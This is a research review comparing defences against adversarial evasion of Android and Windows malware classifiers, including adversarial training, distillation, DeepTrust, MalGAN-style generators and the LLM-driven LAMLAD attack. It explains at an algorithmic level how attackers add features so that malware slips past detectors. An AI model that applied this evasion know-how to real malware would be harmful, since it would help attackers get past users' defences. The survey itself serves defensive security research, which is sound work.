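Grosse, Papernot and colleagues repeated these figures in the conference version of the preprint, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), but interpreted them more cautiously. They suggested that training on too many altered samples makes the network overfit to one style of alteration, and warned that the defence works only against the styles it was trained on. They also noted that an attacker who knows about a defence may be able to get around it.

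In the conference version, the attack also used only 89 of the available manifest features, and for each of the three networks it added one particular feature to more than 80% of the altered samples. Training on a batch of 250 such samples would mostly teach the network about a few features, and the attacker could still try others. This fits the overfitting explanation, though the researchers did not report which features the attack chose after retraining.

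The preprint version calls this experiment "re-training" and the conference version calls it "adversarial training", so a reader of the conference version could judge the min-max method by these weak results. In the Windows experiment, that method reduced evasion far more under a version of the same attack.

### Distillation and feature reduction

Distillation at first looked much better than retraining. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same design to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the original 0 and 1 labels. In both rounds, the softmax function divides the network's raw outputs by a number called the temperature. With raw outputs of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 55% and 45% at a temperature of 10. The more even probabilities are meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in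 its input.

In the experiments by Grosse and colleagues, distillation lowered evasion to 38.5% at best, whereas earlier researchers had reported around 5% on images. The distilled network also missed considerably more unaltered malware, and at a 50% malware share its false positive rate rose from 4% to 6.4%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences on two malware datasets and found that all except adversarial training did worse on malware than on images.

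Kouzemtchenko's replication casts doubt on even the modest gain. When he attacked his distilled networks directly, the evasion rate fell as low as 3.4%. But 95.3% of the malware altered to evade the undefended network also evaded a network distilled at a temperature of 100. Distillation had masked the gradient that the direct attack used to choose which features to add, but adding the right features still worked. Grosse and colleagues did not run this check, so some of their improvement may also have come from masking.

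Reducing the number of features generally made evasion easier. When Grosse and colleagues trained only on manifest features, the evasion rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. When they kept up to 1,600 of the features that were most informative about whether an app was malicious, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed fewer additions. They explained that each remaining feature has more influence on the verdict, so changing one helps the attacker more. The conference version of the paper omits these experiments and calls them inconclusive.

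### DeepTrust and free adversarial training

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) returned to adversarial training with a search that takes less computation, adapted from the "free" adversarial training that Shafahi and colleagues had developed for images. The Windows experiment searched for 50 steps before each update of the network's weights. Free adversarial training changes the alteration only once per update and strengthens it by using the same batch repeatedly.

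The adapted algorithm keeps an alteration vector with one entry per feature, where +1 adds a feature, −1 removes it, and 0 leaves it alone. Training works as follows:

1. Start with an alteration of all 0s.
2. Apply the alteration to a batch of apps, forcing every feature value back into the range from 0 to 1, and update the network's weights on the result.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each feature. Select up to k features that the rules allow to change, either at random or by taking those with the largest gradients.
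4. Move the alteration by +1 or −1 on the selected features, in the direction that raises the loss. If it now changes more than k features, reset some at random, then limit every entry to between −1 and +1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch m times, then carry the alteration over to the next batch.

The algorithm divides the number of passes through the data by m, so reusing each batch doesn't increase the total number of weight updates. Unlike the Windows method, it can remove some features and, as published, makes no exception for benign apps, so it may alter them too.

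Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues first tested adversarial training separately from the rest of their system, using an attack that could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. With k = 100 and m = 2, adversarial training lowered the share of all malware that evaded detection from 84.7% to 62.3% at 25 changes, but only from 94.8% to 90.4% at 100. The false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 1.6%. Since both networks used the same cut-off of 0.5, some of the apparent resistance may come from the adversarially trained network flagging more apps of every kind. A comparison at equal false positive rates would separate the two effects.

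The complete system, DeepTrust, has three other parts:

- **Label smoothing** replaces each 0 or 1 label with a blend of that label and the prediction of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. On its own, with a 20% weight on the forest's prediction, it lowered evasion at 25 changes from 84.7% to 79.4%.
- **A cascade** combines a strongly trained network (k = 100, m = 10, smoothed labels) with a weakly trained one (k = 75, m = 2, ordinary labels). If the first gives a malware score of at least 0.78, the system flags the app. Otherwise, it flags the app if the second gives at least 0.5.
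- **An anomaly detector**, trained on the second network's internal representation of benign apps, helps to settle the remaining cases. It affects the verdict only when the first network's score is between 0.5 and 0.78 and the second network calls the app benign.

The researchers argue that the cascade works because its networks represent apps differently, so an alteration that fools one may fail against the other. In the separate tests, they paired each adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. The most dissimilar pair, which used k = 75, had the lowest evasion rate at 25 changes, 59.9%.

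However, the published figures for these pairs don't fit the stated rules. The cascade flags an app whenever either network scores it at 0.5 or more, so it must catch at least as much unaltered malware as either network alone. Yet the k = 100 network caught 84.2% alone, while its cascade caught 82.2%. Swapping the results of the k = 75 and k = 100 cascades would resolve this, which suggests that two rows of the table may have been switched. If so, the best result at 25 changes belongs to the more similar pair, and the evidence for the researchers' explanation is weaker.

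### The 2025 robustness contest

DeepTrust competed in the Robust Android Malware Detection competition, which the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI organised at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 to test how well the detectors resisted attack. A detector qualified for these tests only if it flagged at most 1% of the benign apps.

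In Track 1, the attack edited Drebin feature vectors directly, changing up to 25, 50 or 100 features. It could add features but remove only some types, so the rule was looser than addition-only. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful sets of changes, recombines them and makes random substitutions. It started from features found in benign apps and had access to the detector's scores but not its weights.

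The table gives evasion rates over all malware, calculated from the published detection rates. The rows for single networks come from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues' own tests outside the contest.

| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
| Strong network alone | 1.7% | 19.8% | 53.0% | 73.4% | 87.6% |
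| Weak network alone | 0.4% | 24.5% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.4% | 24.6% | 85.0% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Drebin | 0.4% | 22.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust won this track, which was decided at 100 changes. DeepTrust detected 19.9% of the altered malware, and the next-best entry, SecSVM, detected 5.4%. They report this as a 266% improvement, though DeepTrust still missed about four out of five malicious apps. SecSVM, one of the contest's baselines, is a linear detector that spreads its weights more evenly across features.

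The weak network did about as well as SecSVM at the same false positive rate, so adversarial training alone didn't guarantee an advantage over a simpler defence. The strong network did much better but flagged too many benign apps to meet the limit on false positives. The cascade brought the false positive rate just under that limit and improved resistance to attacks that made 50 and 100 changes.

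The result may also depend on the attack. The researchers chose their training settings partly by how well the networks resisted the same kind of attack as the contest's on validation data. They also designed the cascade to disrupt a search guided by the detector's score, since the score can come from a different network after each change. As with distillation, altered malware that evades detection may exist even when the search fails to find it. An attack that used both networks' weights to target them directly would show how much of the gain remains.

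In Track 2, the attack modified the apps themselves, for example by injecting permissions or obfuscating names, and discarded changes that prevented an app from being rebuilt. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, but in the researchers' own evaluation it missed 22.3% of the altered malware, barely more than the 21.7% it missed without an attack. The best official entry missed 64.2%. Track 3 measured how well detectors performed on newer apps, and DeepTrust came second to the original Drebin classifier.

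### Controlled comparisons on Drebin networks

DeepTrust's results come from several defences combined. Bostani and colleagues isolated the contribution of adversarial training by comparing models with and without it. They trained more than 1,000 models over six months, using a neural network, a linear classifier and a decision tree, with Drebin features and with a smaller, denser feature set called RAMDA.

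To compare models with different initial detection rates, they measured how much of the possible improvement adversarial training achieved. If an ordinary network detects 40% of altered malware and an adversarially trained one detects 70%, training has gained 30 of the 60 available percentage points, or 50%. They tested the models against PK-Greedy, an attack that uses complete knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which doesn't. Both attacks satisfy the constraints of real apps.

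For most of the training runs, Bostani and colleagues used two searches that edit feature vectors without checking whether a working app could have those features. One was JSMA, the image attack that Grosse and colleagues adapted. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which tends to find alterations that the model misclassifies with greater confidence. Of 240 models trained with JSMA, 120 resisted the realistic attacks better than their PGD-trained counterparts, although the min-max argument would favour PGD because PGD finds higher losses. The comparison included all three types of model, and PGD generally worked better for linear classifiers on Drebin features.

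Of the 20 neural networks trained with JSMA on Drebin features, 12 gained more than half of the possible improvement against PK-Greedy, compared with 17 of 20 on RAMDA features. The researchers attribute the difference to RAMDA's smaller feature space, where a search can cover more of the weaknesses. The feature-reduction results of Grosse and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but their networks had no adversarial training. Fewer features may make an undefended network easier to evade and the training search more thorough.

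Training on realistic alterations gave narrow protection. A Drebin network trained with PK-Greedy gained 63.6% in robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA gained 59.3% and 48.4% against the same two attacks, even though some of JSMA's alterations might be impossible in a real app. Bostani and colleagues found that training protected better against a later attack when both the training search and that attack changed many of the same features. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' warning about styles of alteration and is one reason to consider training against several attacks at once.

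Bostani and colleagues made between 10% and 100% of the malware available for alteration in each pass through the data. Unlike in the 2016 experiment, larger shares often made neural networks more robust. Grosse and colleagues may have seen harm with 250 samples because they used one fixed batch, whereas Bostani and colleagues' search generated new samples as the network changed.

Adversarial training didn't noticeably reduce the performance of neural networks on unaltered apps when they used Drebin features. The F1 score was 88.9% with ordinary training, 89.0% after training with JSMA and 89.7% after training with PGD, both with up to 50 changes. The linear classifier's F1 score, however, fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when PGD could change 100 features.

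The attacker in these tests had the same limit on changes as the search used in training, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker exceeds it. The researchers found that the same model's F1 score could vary between runs, and they responded by fixing the random seeds instead of repeating each run. The gap between 48.4% and 0.3% is probably too large to be chance, but small differences between settings are less reliable.

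Computing time limits how far researchers can test realistic training. JSMA and PGD need less than a tenth of a second per altered sample, whereas modifying an actual app takes more than 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by working out in advance how each permitted app change affects the features. Even so, training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours per pass through the data.

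## How long does retraining against MalGAN and similar generators hold?

The attacks described so far run a new search for every malware sample. Hu and Tan instead trained a neural network, the generator, to propose additions to any sample in a single calculation. They named the method MalGAN after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. A detector retrained on MalGAN's output caught every altered sample, but after they retrained the generator for one pass through the data, the detector caught none of the newly altered samples.

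### How MalGAN chooses additions

MalGAN's attacker sees only the target detector's verdicts, which have no gradient. The attacker therefore trains a second network, the substitute detector, to imitate the target and supply gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator takes a malware vector and ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The random numbers allow it to propose different additions for the same malware.
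2. Outputs above 0.5 become 1 and the others become 0. A logical OR with the original vector then keeps all the malware's own features.
3. The target detector labels the altered malware and a batch of benign programs.
4. The substitute adjusts its weights to agree with those labels, including any that are wrong.
5. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the probability of "malicious" that the substitute gives to the altered malware.

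The rounding in step 2 would block the gradient needed in step 5, because a tiny change in the generator's output usually makes no difference after rounding. In step 5, Hu and Tan therefore give the substitute an unrounded version of the altered malware. This version is max(m, o), taken feature by feature, where m is the original vector and o is the generator's output.

Suppose the malware's feature vector m is [1, 0, 0] and the generator's output o is [0.3, 0.8, 0.4]. The target detector receives [1, 1, 0], the result of rounding o and combining it with m by OR. The substitute receives their smooth maximum, [1, 0.8, 0.4]. If a higher value for feature 3 would lower the substitute's malware score, the generator learns to raise its output of 0.4, and the feature is added once that output passes 0.5. Feature 1 stays at 1 whatever the generator outputs, so no gradient passes through it. MalGAN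 therefore can't waste steps on features the malware already has, as BCA apparently did.

### Evasion before retraining

Hu and Tan downloaded about 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and recorded which of 160 Windows system functions each one used. They attacked five types of classifier and a vote among all five. The attacker and the detector had the same training data in one experiment and separate data in another. The table gives the share of test malware detected.

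| Detector | Unaltered, shared data | Altered, shared data | Unaltered, separate data | Altered, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
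| Vote | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

Separate training data barely helped the detectors. Hu and Tan suggest that the tree-based models were slightly more robust because their structure differs most from the substitute detector's.

They also tried the Grosse attack on the random forest, using the gradients of a substitute trained on ordinary programs. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. After the attack added a few features, the samples no longer resembled the substitute's training data, so the substitute predicted the forest's verdicts badly. Retraining the substitute on altered malware lowered detection to 46.18% on the training samples, but only to 90.12% on the test samples. MalGAN avoids much of this problem by collecting the detector's verdicts on its latest output throughout training.

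Hu and Tan contrast their near-zero detection rates with the 40% to 84% misclassification rates that Grosse and colleagues reported. But the Grosse attack could add at most 20 features, while MalGAN has no such limit, and Hu and Tan don't report how many features it added.

If a detector with only 160 features classifies as benign some vector with nearly all of them switched on, an attacker can turn almost any malware sample into that vector just by adding features. A generator would then need to find only one such vector to hide most of the collection.

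### Ten rounds of retraining

For the retraining experiment, Hu and Tan used only the random forest. They played the part of an antivirus company that has collected enough altered malware to train on:

| Stage | Altered training malware detected | Altered test malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| After retraining the forest on MalGAN's output | 100% | 100% |
| After retraining MalGAN against the new forest | 0% | 0% |

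The generator needed at most one epoch (one pass through the training data) to go from the first row to the second. In the original attack on a random forest, detection had taken about 40 epochs to fall close to zero. Hu and Tan alternated the two kinds of retraining ten times and got the same result each time. They concluded that machine-learning detectors can hardly work under these conditions, because companies take a long time to collect and label new samples, while attackers can respond at once.

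The 100% differs from the 0% because it covers only the additions that one version of the generator proposed, whereas the min-max objective counts the worst addition available. If the old generator always turned [1,0,0] into [1,1,0], a forest retrained on that vector could still classify [1,0,1] as benign, and the updated generator would only have to produce [1,0,1] to evade it.

The ten alternations differ from adversarial training in more than speed. The defender in this experiment fits each batch completely before seeing the next attack, whereas SLEIPNIR searches for new attacks after every small update. Hu and Tan also don't say whether the forest's training data still included the altered malware from earlier rounds. If it didn't, the generator could have reused changes that had worked before.

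The experiment is therefore good evidence against occasional retraining but weak evidence against adversarial training, because Hu and Tan neither trained a detector against a generator that kept adapting during training nor capped the number of additions. They also did not report how the retrained forest performed on unaltered malware and benign programs. A forest could catch all of MalGAN's output by flagging every program with an unusually long list of functions, and the table wouldn't show how many benign programs it also flagged.

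### The number of verdicts MalGAN needs

MalGAN queries the target detector on every altered sample in every training step. Hu and Tan don't report the total number of queries, but we can estimate it roughly from their setup. When MalGAN and the detector shared data, Hu and Tan used 80% of the 180,000 programs for training and set aside a quarter of those to validate MalGAN. That left 108,000 programs, including about 32,000 malware samples. Forty epochs would then require about 1.3 million queries on altered malware, and the single epoch of retraining would require about 32,000.

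An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test samples privately and as often as necessary. Hu and Tan assume this kind of access when they say that malware authors can obtain each updated release. If the detector runs on a company's servers, the company can limit the number of submissions or look for bursts of similar files. A real attacker would also have to build a program for each vector before submitting it. The ten rounds therefore apply to a detector that anyone can query freely, and attackers could recover much more slowly against one with restricted access.

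Improved MalGAN, a 2019 variant, reduced some of the attacker's other advantages. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), the attacker and the detector use different lists of functions, and the attacker trains on one malware sample instead of many. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) adds that the original software loaded the detector into the attack program, while the improved version received only the detector's verdicts, which the attacker still needs.

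The poster *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial* argues that attackers can rarely identify every feature a detector uses, and that fooling a classifier based on function calls isn't enough to get past real products, which also use other evidence.

### MalGAN on other data

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi rebuilt MalGAN and found that its results varied widely. It hid no malware from a network trained with 500 Drebin features, and the network even detected altered versions of malware that it had missed before. On a small dataset with 330 Android permissions as features, MalGAN hid 77.1% of the malware.

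The generator made an average of 227 changes in the first case and 164 in the second, switching on nearly half of all features. Malware altered this heavily could be easy to recognise once a detector has seen some of it, which may be why Hu and Tan's retrained forest reached 100%. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest penalising the generator for large changes. *Adversarial attacks on mobile malware detection* (2019) capped the amount of change and still reported that 99% of attempts bypassed detection on Android data, so a generator doesn't necessarily need unlimited additions.

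Podschwadt and Takabi also tested MalGAN against a network adversarially trained with dFGSM on the permissions data. This is closer to the missing experiment, although the training used a different attack. Evasion under dFGSM fell from 100% to 7.8%, but evasion under MalGAN fell only from 77.1% to 62.5%. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, so the drop under MalGAN amounts to about seven apps. However, two generator-based entries in a 2019 contest failed against defended models.

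Other researchers trained detectors on malware variants made by generators. Taheri and Javidan (2019) reported that training an Android detector on GAN-made variants improved its detection rate by up to 50%. In *LSGAN-AT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) changed MalGAN's network design and replaced its logarithmic loss with a squared one, then trained a neural detector on the modified generator's output. The table gives the share of altered test malware that each trained detector caught.

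| Detector trained on samples from | Caught from LSGAN | Caught from MalGAN |
|---|---|---|
| LSGAN | 65.33% | 52.20% |
| MalGAN | 40.88% | 51.46% |

An ordinary neural network caught only 1.09% of LSGAN's samples, so the training helped considerably. But even detectors trained on output from the same generator missed between a third and a half of the malware. Hu and Tan's 100% is therefore not a typical result of retraining, even before the attacker responds. Wang and colleagues don't describe retraining the generator against the hardened detector.

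Their figures may also be optimistic. The 65.33% came from the best of the five feature-list sizes they compared, which had 128 features. The other four gave between 38% and 54%. The paper also doesn't explain why the most important features are Windows functions when the benign programs come from AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps.

### Mal-D2GAN's retraining table

Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) repeated the retraining experiment with more types of detector in *Mal-D2GAN*. Their generator has to fool two networks. One imitates the target detector, as in MalGAN, and the other learns to tell the generator's output from benign programs. They used 20,000 Windows files, 70% of them malicious, and 160 features recording which functions each program called in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

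Before retraining, Mal-D2GAN reduced detection of test malware to 2.38% for a random forest and to at most 0.18% for seven other detectors. The original MalGAN evaded detection much less often in this comparison than in Hu and Tan's paper. The random forest caught 31.80% of MalGAN's samples, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each program with the most similar training examples, caught 61.31%. One possible reason is that Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, about half as many as Hu and Tan's generator needed to bring a random forest's detection rate close to zero.

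Five of the detectors were then retrained on altered malware, and each caught 100% of it. The table gives their detection rates after the generator was updated as well.

| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 0.88% | 20.07% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 14.37% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.00% | 100% | 43.61% |
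| Nearest neighbours | 14.66% | 11.14% | 87.29% |

Mal-D2GAN's column largely reproduces Hu and Tan's result. The strangest entries are the two 100% detection rates for Mal-LSGAN, an earlier variant with a squared loss. Taken literally, they mean that updating Mal-LSGAN did not help it evade the retrained random forest or gradient boosting detectors at all, although before retraining it had cut their detection rates to 20.59% and 14.07%, respectively. Hoang and colleagues say only that Mal-LSGAN performs well against the other three detectors.

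Those two detectors may have become resistant to Mal-LSGAN, but it is at least as likely that the generator failed to update. When a detector flags every altered sample, its verdicts don't show which additions are more promising. If the substitute also becomes almost certain that every altered sample is malicious, its gradients can shrink until the generator stops learning. Hoang and colleagues list five epochs for retraining, which leaves little time to recover. They also mention retraining the detector "5 times" and "5 rounds" for Mal-LSGAN, so it isn't clear how many times they alternated between training the detector and the generator. The table may also contain an error. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

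After retraining, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 87.29% of MalGAN's samples, but the same type of detector caught only 14.66% of Mal-D2GAN's. Each detector had trained on output from the generator that later attacked it, so the columns don't compare three attacks on one model. They do show how much the apparent benefit of retraining depends on the attacker's skill and training time. AAGAN, an Android generator that Hoang and colleagues describe, succeeded 99% of the time at first and 89% after five rounds of retraining.

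### LAMLAD and attacks without queries

All these generators learn from the target's verdicts. LAMLAD, which Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) introduced in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, works without them. One language model adds a Drebin feature to the malware's list. Another, which isn't told what has changed, judges whether the list looks malicious and explains why. The first model uses the explanation to add another feature or replace its latest addition, but never removes an original one. The exchange ends when the second model labels the list benign or after ten attempts, and the result is run through the target detector only afterward.

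The second model serves the same purpose as MalGAN's substitute but never learns from the target. Access to Android's developer documentation makes it a good detector. With that documentation, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 97.8% of unaltered malware and flagged 1.8% of benign apps, compared with 81.4% and 14.1% without it.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam used LAMLAD to attack a linear classifier, boosted decision trees and a neural network, all trained on a collection of 40,000 apps. With Gemini in both roles, LAMLAD hid 97.1%, 96.7% and 97.5%, respectively, of the malware that these detectors had previously caught. With GPT-4o in both roles, it hid 88.8%, 86.2% and 91.3%.

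These results are surprisingly strong. The Gemini pair needed 3.06 attempts on average, and each attempt adds at most one net feature, so about three additions were usually enough. The Grosse attack averaged 11 or more additions on its Android networks, even though it had access to all their weights. The comparison is loose because the datasets and models differ, but an independent replication would be valuable. Hu and Tan's experiment with a substitute that was never shown altered malware is another reason for caution, since the forest still caught 91% of the malware produced with that substitute.

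To defend the detectors, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam retrained them with 200 altered samples added to the training data, 50 from each of the four pairings of GPT-4o and Gemini. This is retraining on a fixed batch, although they call it adversarial training. They report that attack success fell by 40–48% for the boosted trees, and by an average of 33% for the neural network and 31% for the linear classifier.

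The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative reductions, but the difference is small because the average success rate was over 90% before retraining. Either way, roughly half of the attacks still worked against the trees, and over 60% worked against the other two detectors. The paper gives no detection or false positive rates on unaltered apps after retraining, so we can't tell how retraining affected accuracy on those apps.

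A reduction of this size from only 200 samples in a training set of about 32,000 apps suggests that the language models often choose the same few features. If that is the explanation, the protection could disappear once the attacker avoids those features. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam propose looking for such repeated choices in future work.

LAMLAD can't make that adjustment by itself because it never receives the target's verdicts. Running it again after the detector has changed would produce much the same additions, especially since the researchers set the language models to give the most repeatable answers. The reported drop therefore measures resistance to an attacker who doesn't react to the defence. An attacker who submitted even a few samples to the retrained detector could find out which additions had stopped working and prompt the language model to try others, but the researchers did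 not test this.

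## Does training against several attacks at once give broader protection?

A detector trained against several attacks is usually harder to evade than one trained against a single attack, but most of the gain is against attacks similar to those used in training. Attacks that work differently, such as those that copy the features of benign apps, still get a lot of malware past the detector.

### Why one search leaves gaps

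Attacks vary widely in how many features they change. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, measured this on an undefended Android network. JSMA, which changes one feature at a time, made an average of 4.5 changes per app, while a version of PGD that moves every feature at once made 2,773. A network trained only on malware from this PGD attack could learn to flag long feature lists and still miss an app with five well-chosen additions. This may have happened with the dFGSM-trained Windows network.

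In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Drebin features against a PGD search that uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each feature. The network detected 95.1% of malware altered by the same search, but only 60.8% under the Grosse attack and 61.1% under BCA, both of which change few features.

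Li and colleagues describe a version of BCA that only turns 0s into 1s. In this experiment, it let all the malware evade their undefended network, as the Grosse attack did. This supports the idea that the original BCA did poorly in the 2018 Windows experiment because it got stuck on features that were already present, although the two experiments used different data and code.

### Average loss and worst loss

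Suppose a trainer has k searches, and Aᵢ(x) is the altered vector that search i produces from malware sample x. One remedy is to average the loss over the searches. With s programs, r of them malicious, the goal is:

minimise over θ: (1/s) × [ sum over the r malware samples of (1/k) × (L(θ, A₁(x), 1) + … + L(θ, Aₖ(x), 1)) + sum over the s − r benign programs of L(θ, x, 0) ]

Another is to count only the search that does best on each sample:

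minimise over θ: (1/s) × [ sum over the r malware samples of max over i of L(θ, Aᵢ(x), 1) + sum over the s − r benign programs of L(θ, x, 0) ]

The worst-case version is closer to the original min-max objective. If every search stays within the allowed set, the highest loss found across them is at least as close to the true maximum as the loss found by any single search.

The two objectives can prefer different detectors. Here are the losses of two invented detectors on one malware sample. The first attack adds a few features and the second adds many:

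| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after few additions | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Loss after many additions | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Worst | 1.0 | 0.6 |

C has the lower average loss, but D has the lower worst-case loss. A loss above 0.69 means the detector misses the sample, so C misses it under the second attack, while D catches it under both.

The worst-case objective doesn't always select the better detector, though. If C's losses were 0.1 and 0.9 and D's were both 0.8, it would still select D, which would now miss the sample under both attacks. C would stop an attacker who knew only the first attack.

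Both methods must run all k searches before each update, so they need roughly k times as much searching as training on one attack. A third remedy is to combine several networks, which can be trained on different attacks.

### Li and Li's mixture of attacks

Li and Li used the worst-case approach with four versions of PGD. Each takes repeated steps that raise the loss, then rounds the result to a valid feature vector:

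- PGD-ℓ1 changes the feature with the largest gradient.
- PGD-ℓ2 moves features in proportion to their gradients.
- PGD-ℓ∞ moves every feature by the same amount, as the gradient-sign methods do.
- PGD-Adam uses the Adam optimiser to set the steps.

They kept the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features. The searches could add permissions, app components, calls and network addresses, and remove some features that an attacker can rename or hide. The searches could not directly change the features that record which permissions an app uses, because these depend on other features. The training objective added the worst loss to the ordinary loss on unaltered malware.

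Li and Li also trained two ensembles. Each converts a weighted sum of several networks' raw outputs into probabilities. The weights are learned during training, can't be negative, and must sum to 1. During training, the searches attack the whole ensemble. In the second, "diversified" ensemble, each network except one also trains on malware altered by its own assigned search, while the remaining network learns from unaltered programs. The aim is for the networks to make different mistakes.

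The researchers tested the detectors on 800 malicious apps from Drebin and 800 from a set of AndroZoo apps from the second half of 2017. Every attack in the table except Mimicry×30 was white-box, and the PGD searches could take up to ten times as many steps as in training. The table gives the percentage of malware still detected. "Single" is a network trained with rFGSM alone, "mixture" is one trained on the worst of the four searches, and "ensemble" is the diversified version.

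| Attack | In the training mixture? | Drebin: single | Drebin: mixture | Drebin: ensemble | AndroZoo: single | AndroZoo: mixture | AndroZoo: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | Yes | 41.5 | 90.1 | 89.8 | 37.9 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | Yes | 48.8 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 97.8 | 52.4 | 88.1 |
| Worst of the four | Yes | 30.1 | 71.1 | 79.6 | 37.3 | 42.3 | 82.8 |
| Worst of the four, repeated | Partly | 22.8 | 65.1 | 52.8 | 36.0 | 29.8 | 72.8 |
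| Grosse attack | No | 58.5 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 39.0 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| GDKDE | No | 66.8 | 70.1 | 71.1 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 50.9 |
| Mimicry×30 | No | 62.1 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 2.8 | 22.9 | 46.3 |

The repeated attack takes the worst result from the four searches and restarts all four from it, for up to five rounds. GDKDE follows the gradient but also pulls malware towards regions where benign apps are common. Mimicry×30 imitates 30 benign apps one at a time and keeps a version that evades the detector, without needing the network's weights.

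On Drebin, training on the mixture raised detection by 49 percentage points under PGD-ℓ1 and by 41 points under the worst of the four attacks. Detection rose less under attacks that worked differently, by 18 points under Mimicry×30 and 3 points under GDKDE. With only 800 apps, the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

Detection also rose by 34 points under the Grosse attack, which was not in the mixture either. But the Grosse attack changes one feature at a time, much as PGD-ℓ1 does, and Li and colleagues note that PGD-ℓ1 becomes BCA when it can only add features. Because both attacks resemble PGD-ℓ1, gains against them are weak evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

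On AndroZoo, detection under the two imitation attacks rose by about 20 percentage points, but from a very low level. The mixture-trained network still missed 77% of malware under Mimicry×30.

Training on a mixture of attacks can also weaken protection against an attack in the mixture. On AndroZoo, the mixture-trained network detected 52.4% of malware under PGD-ℓ∞, compared with 97.8% for the rFGSM-trained network. Li and Li explain the gap by saying that a network trained on four attacks resists each one less well than a network that concentrates on it. The worst-case objective may widen the gap, because an attack that rarely produces the highest loss contributes few training examples.

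### When the ensemble helped

Li and Li concluded that an ensemble helps when its networks are already robust enough. They supported this with an inequality: if the networks' errors don't tend to cancel out, the ensemble's error is at least the smallest individual error divided by the number of networks. This lower bound allows an ensemble to do better than its best member, but it doesn't show that a given ensemble will help, because it puts no upper limit on the error.

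The experiment only partly fits their conclusion. Under the repeated attack on Drebin, the single mixture-trained network detected 65.1% of malware, the diversified ensemble 52.8%, and the plain ensemble 38.3%. On AndroZoo, the single network detected only 29.8%, while the ensembles detected 72.8% and 59.6%. The single network wasn't a member of the ensembles, so the experiment doesn't directly test their conclusion, but the results make it hard to predict when combining networks will improve detection.

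Some of the improvement on AndroZoo may also come from the diversified ensemble flagging more apps of any kind. Its false positive rate was 3.7%, compared with 2.1% for the single network.

These results don't show how training on a mixture of attacks would affect detectors that use Windows import features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained each of their Windows networks against at most one attack, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding the Grosse attack to rFGSM training would have closed the gap between the two.

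### The AICS 2019 challenge

The defenders in the experiments above chose the attacks they would face, but the AICS 2019 challenge tested defences against attacks that the entrants didn't know. MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised the challenge with a workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security. KDD 2019 had a separate contest, the Robust Malware Detection Challenge, where one entry, AME-AT, used a mixture of experts.

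The task was to classify Windows malware as viruses, worms, trojans, packed malware or adware. The data included no benign programs, so a successful attack made a detector choose the wrong class of malware. The organisers ran the programs and recorded single Windows function calls and sequences of two or three as 106,428 features, replacing the function names with numbers. Entrants received 12,536 labelled training samples and 3,133 unlabelled test samples, some of them altered.

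Li and colleagues couldn't tell which changes would keep the malware working, so they trained on small changes to the feature values without requiring that the program still run. They called this adversarial regularization. Their entry combined ten networks, each using a random half of the features:

1. They converted the feature values to 0s and 1s, so that small changes in a value would often disappear.
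2. During training, they ran a 55-step search with Adam from five random starting points and kept the result with the highest loss.
3. Four of the networks also used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the original input from an altered one.
4. The ensemble averaged the ten networks' probabilities.

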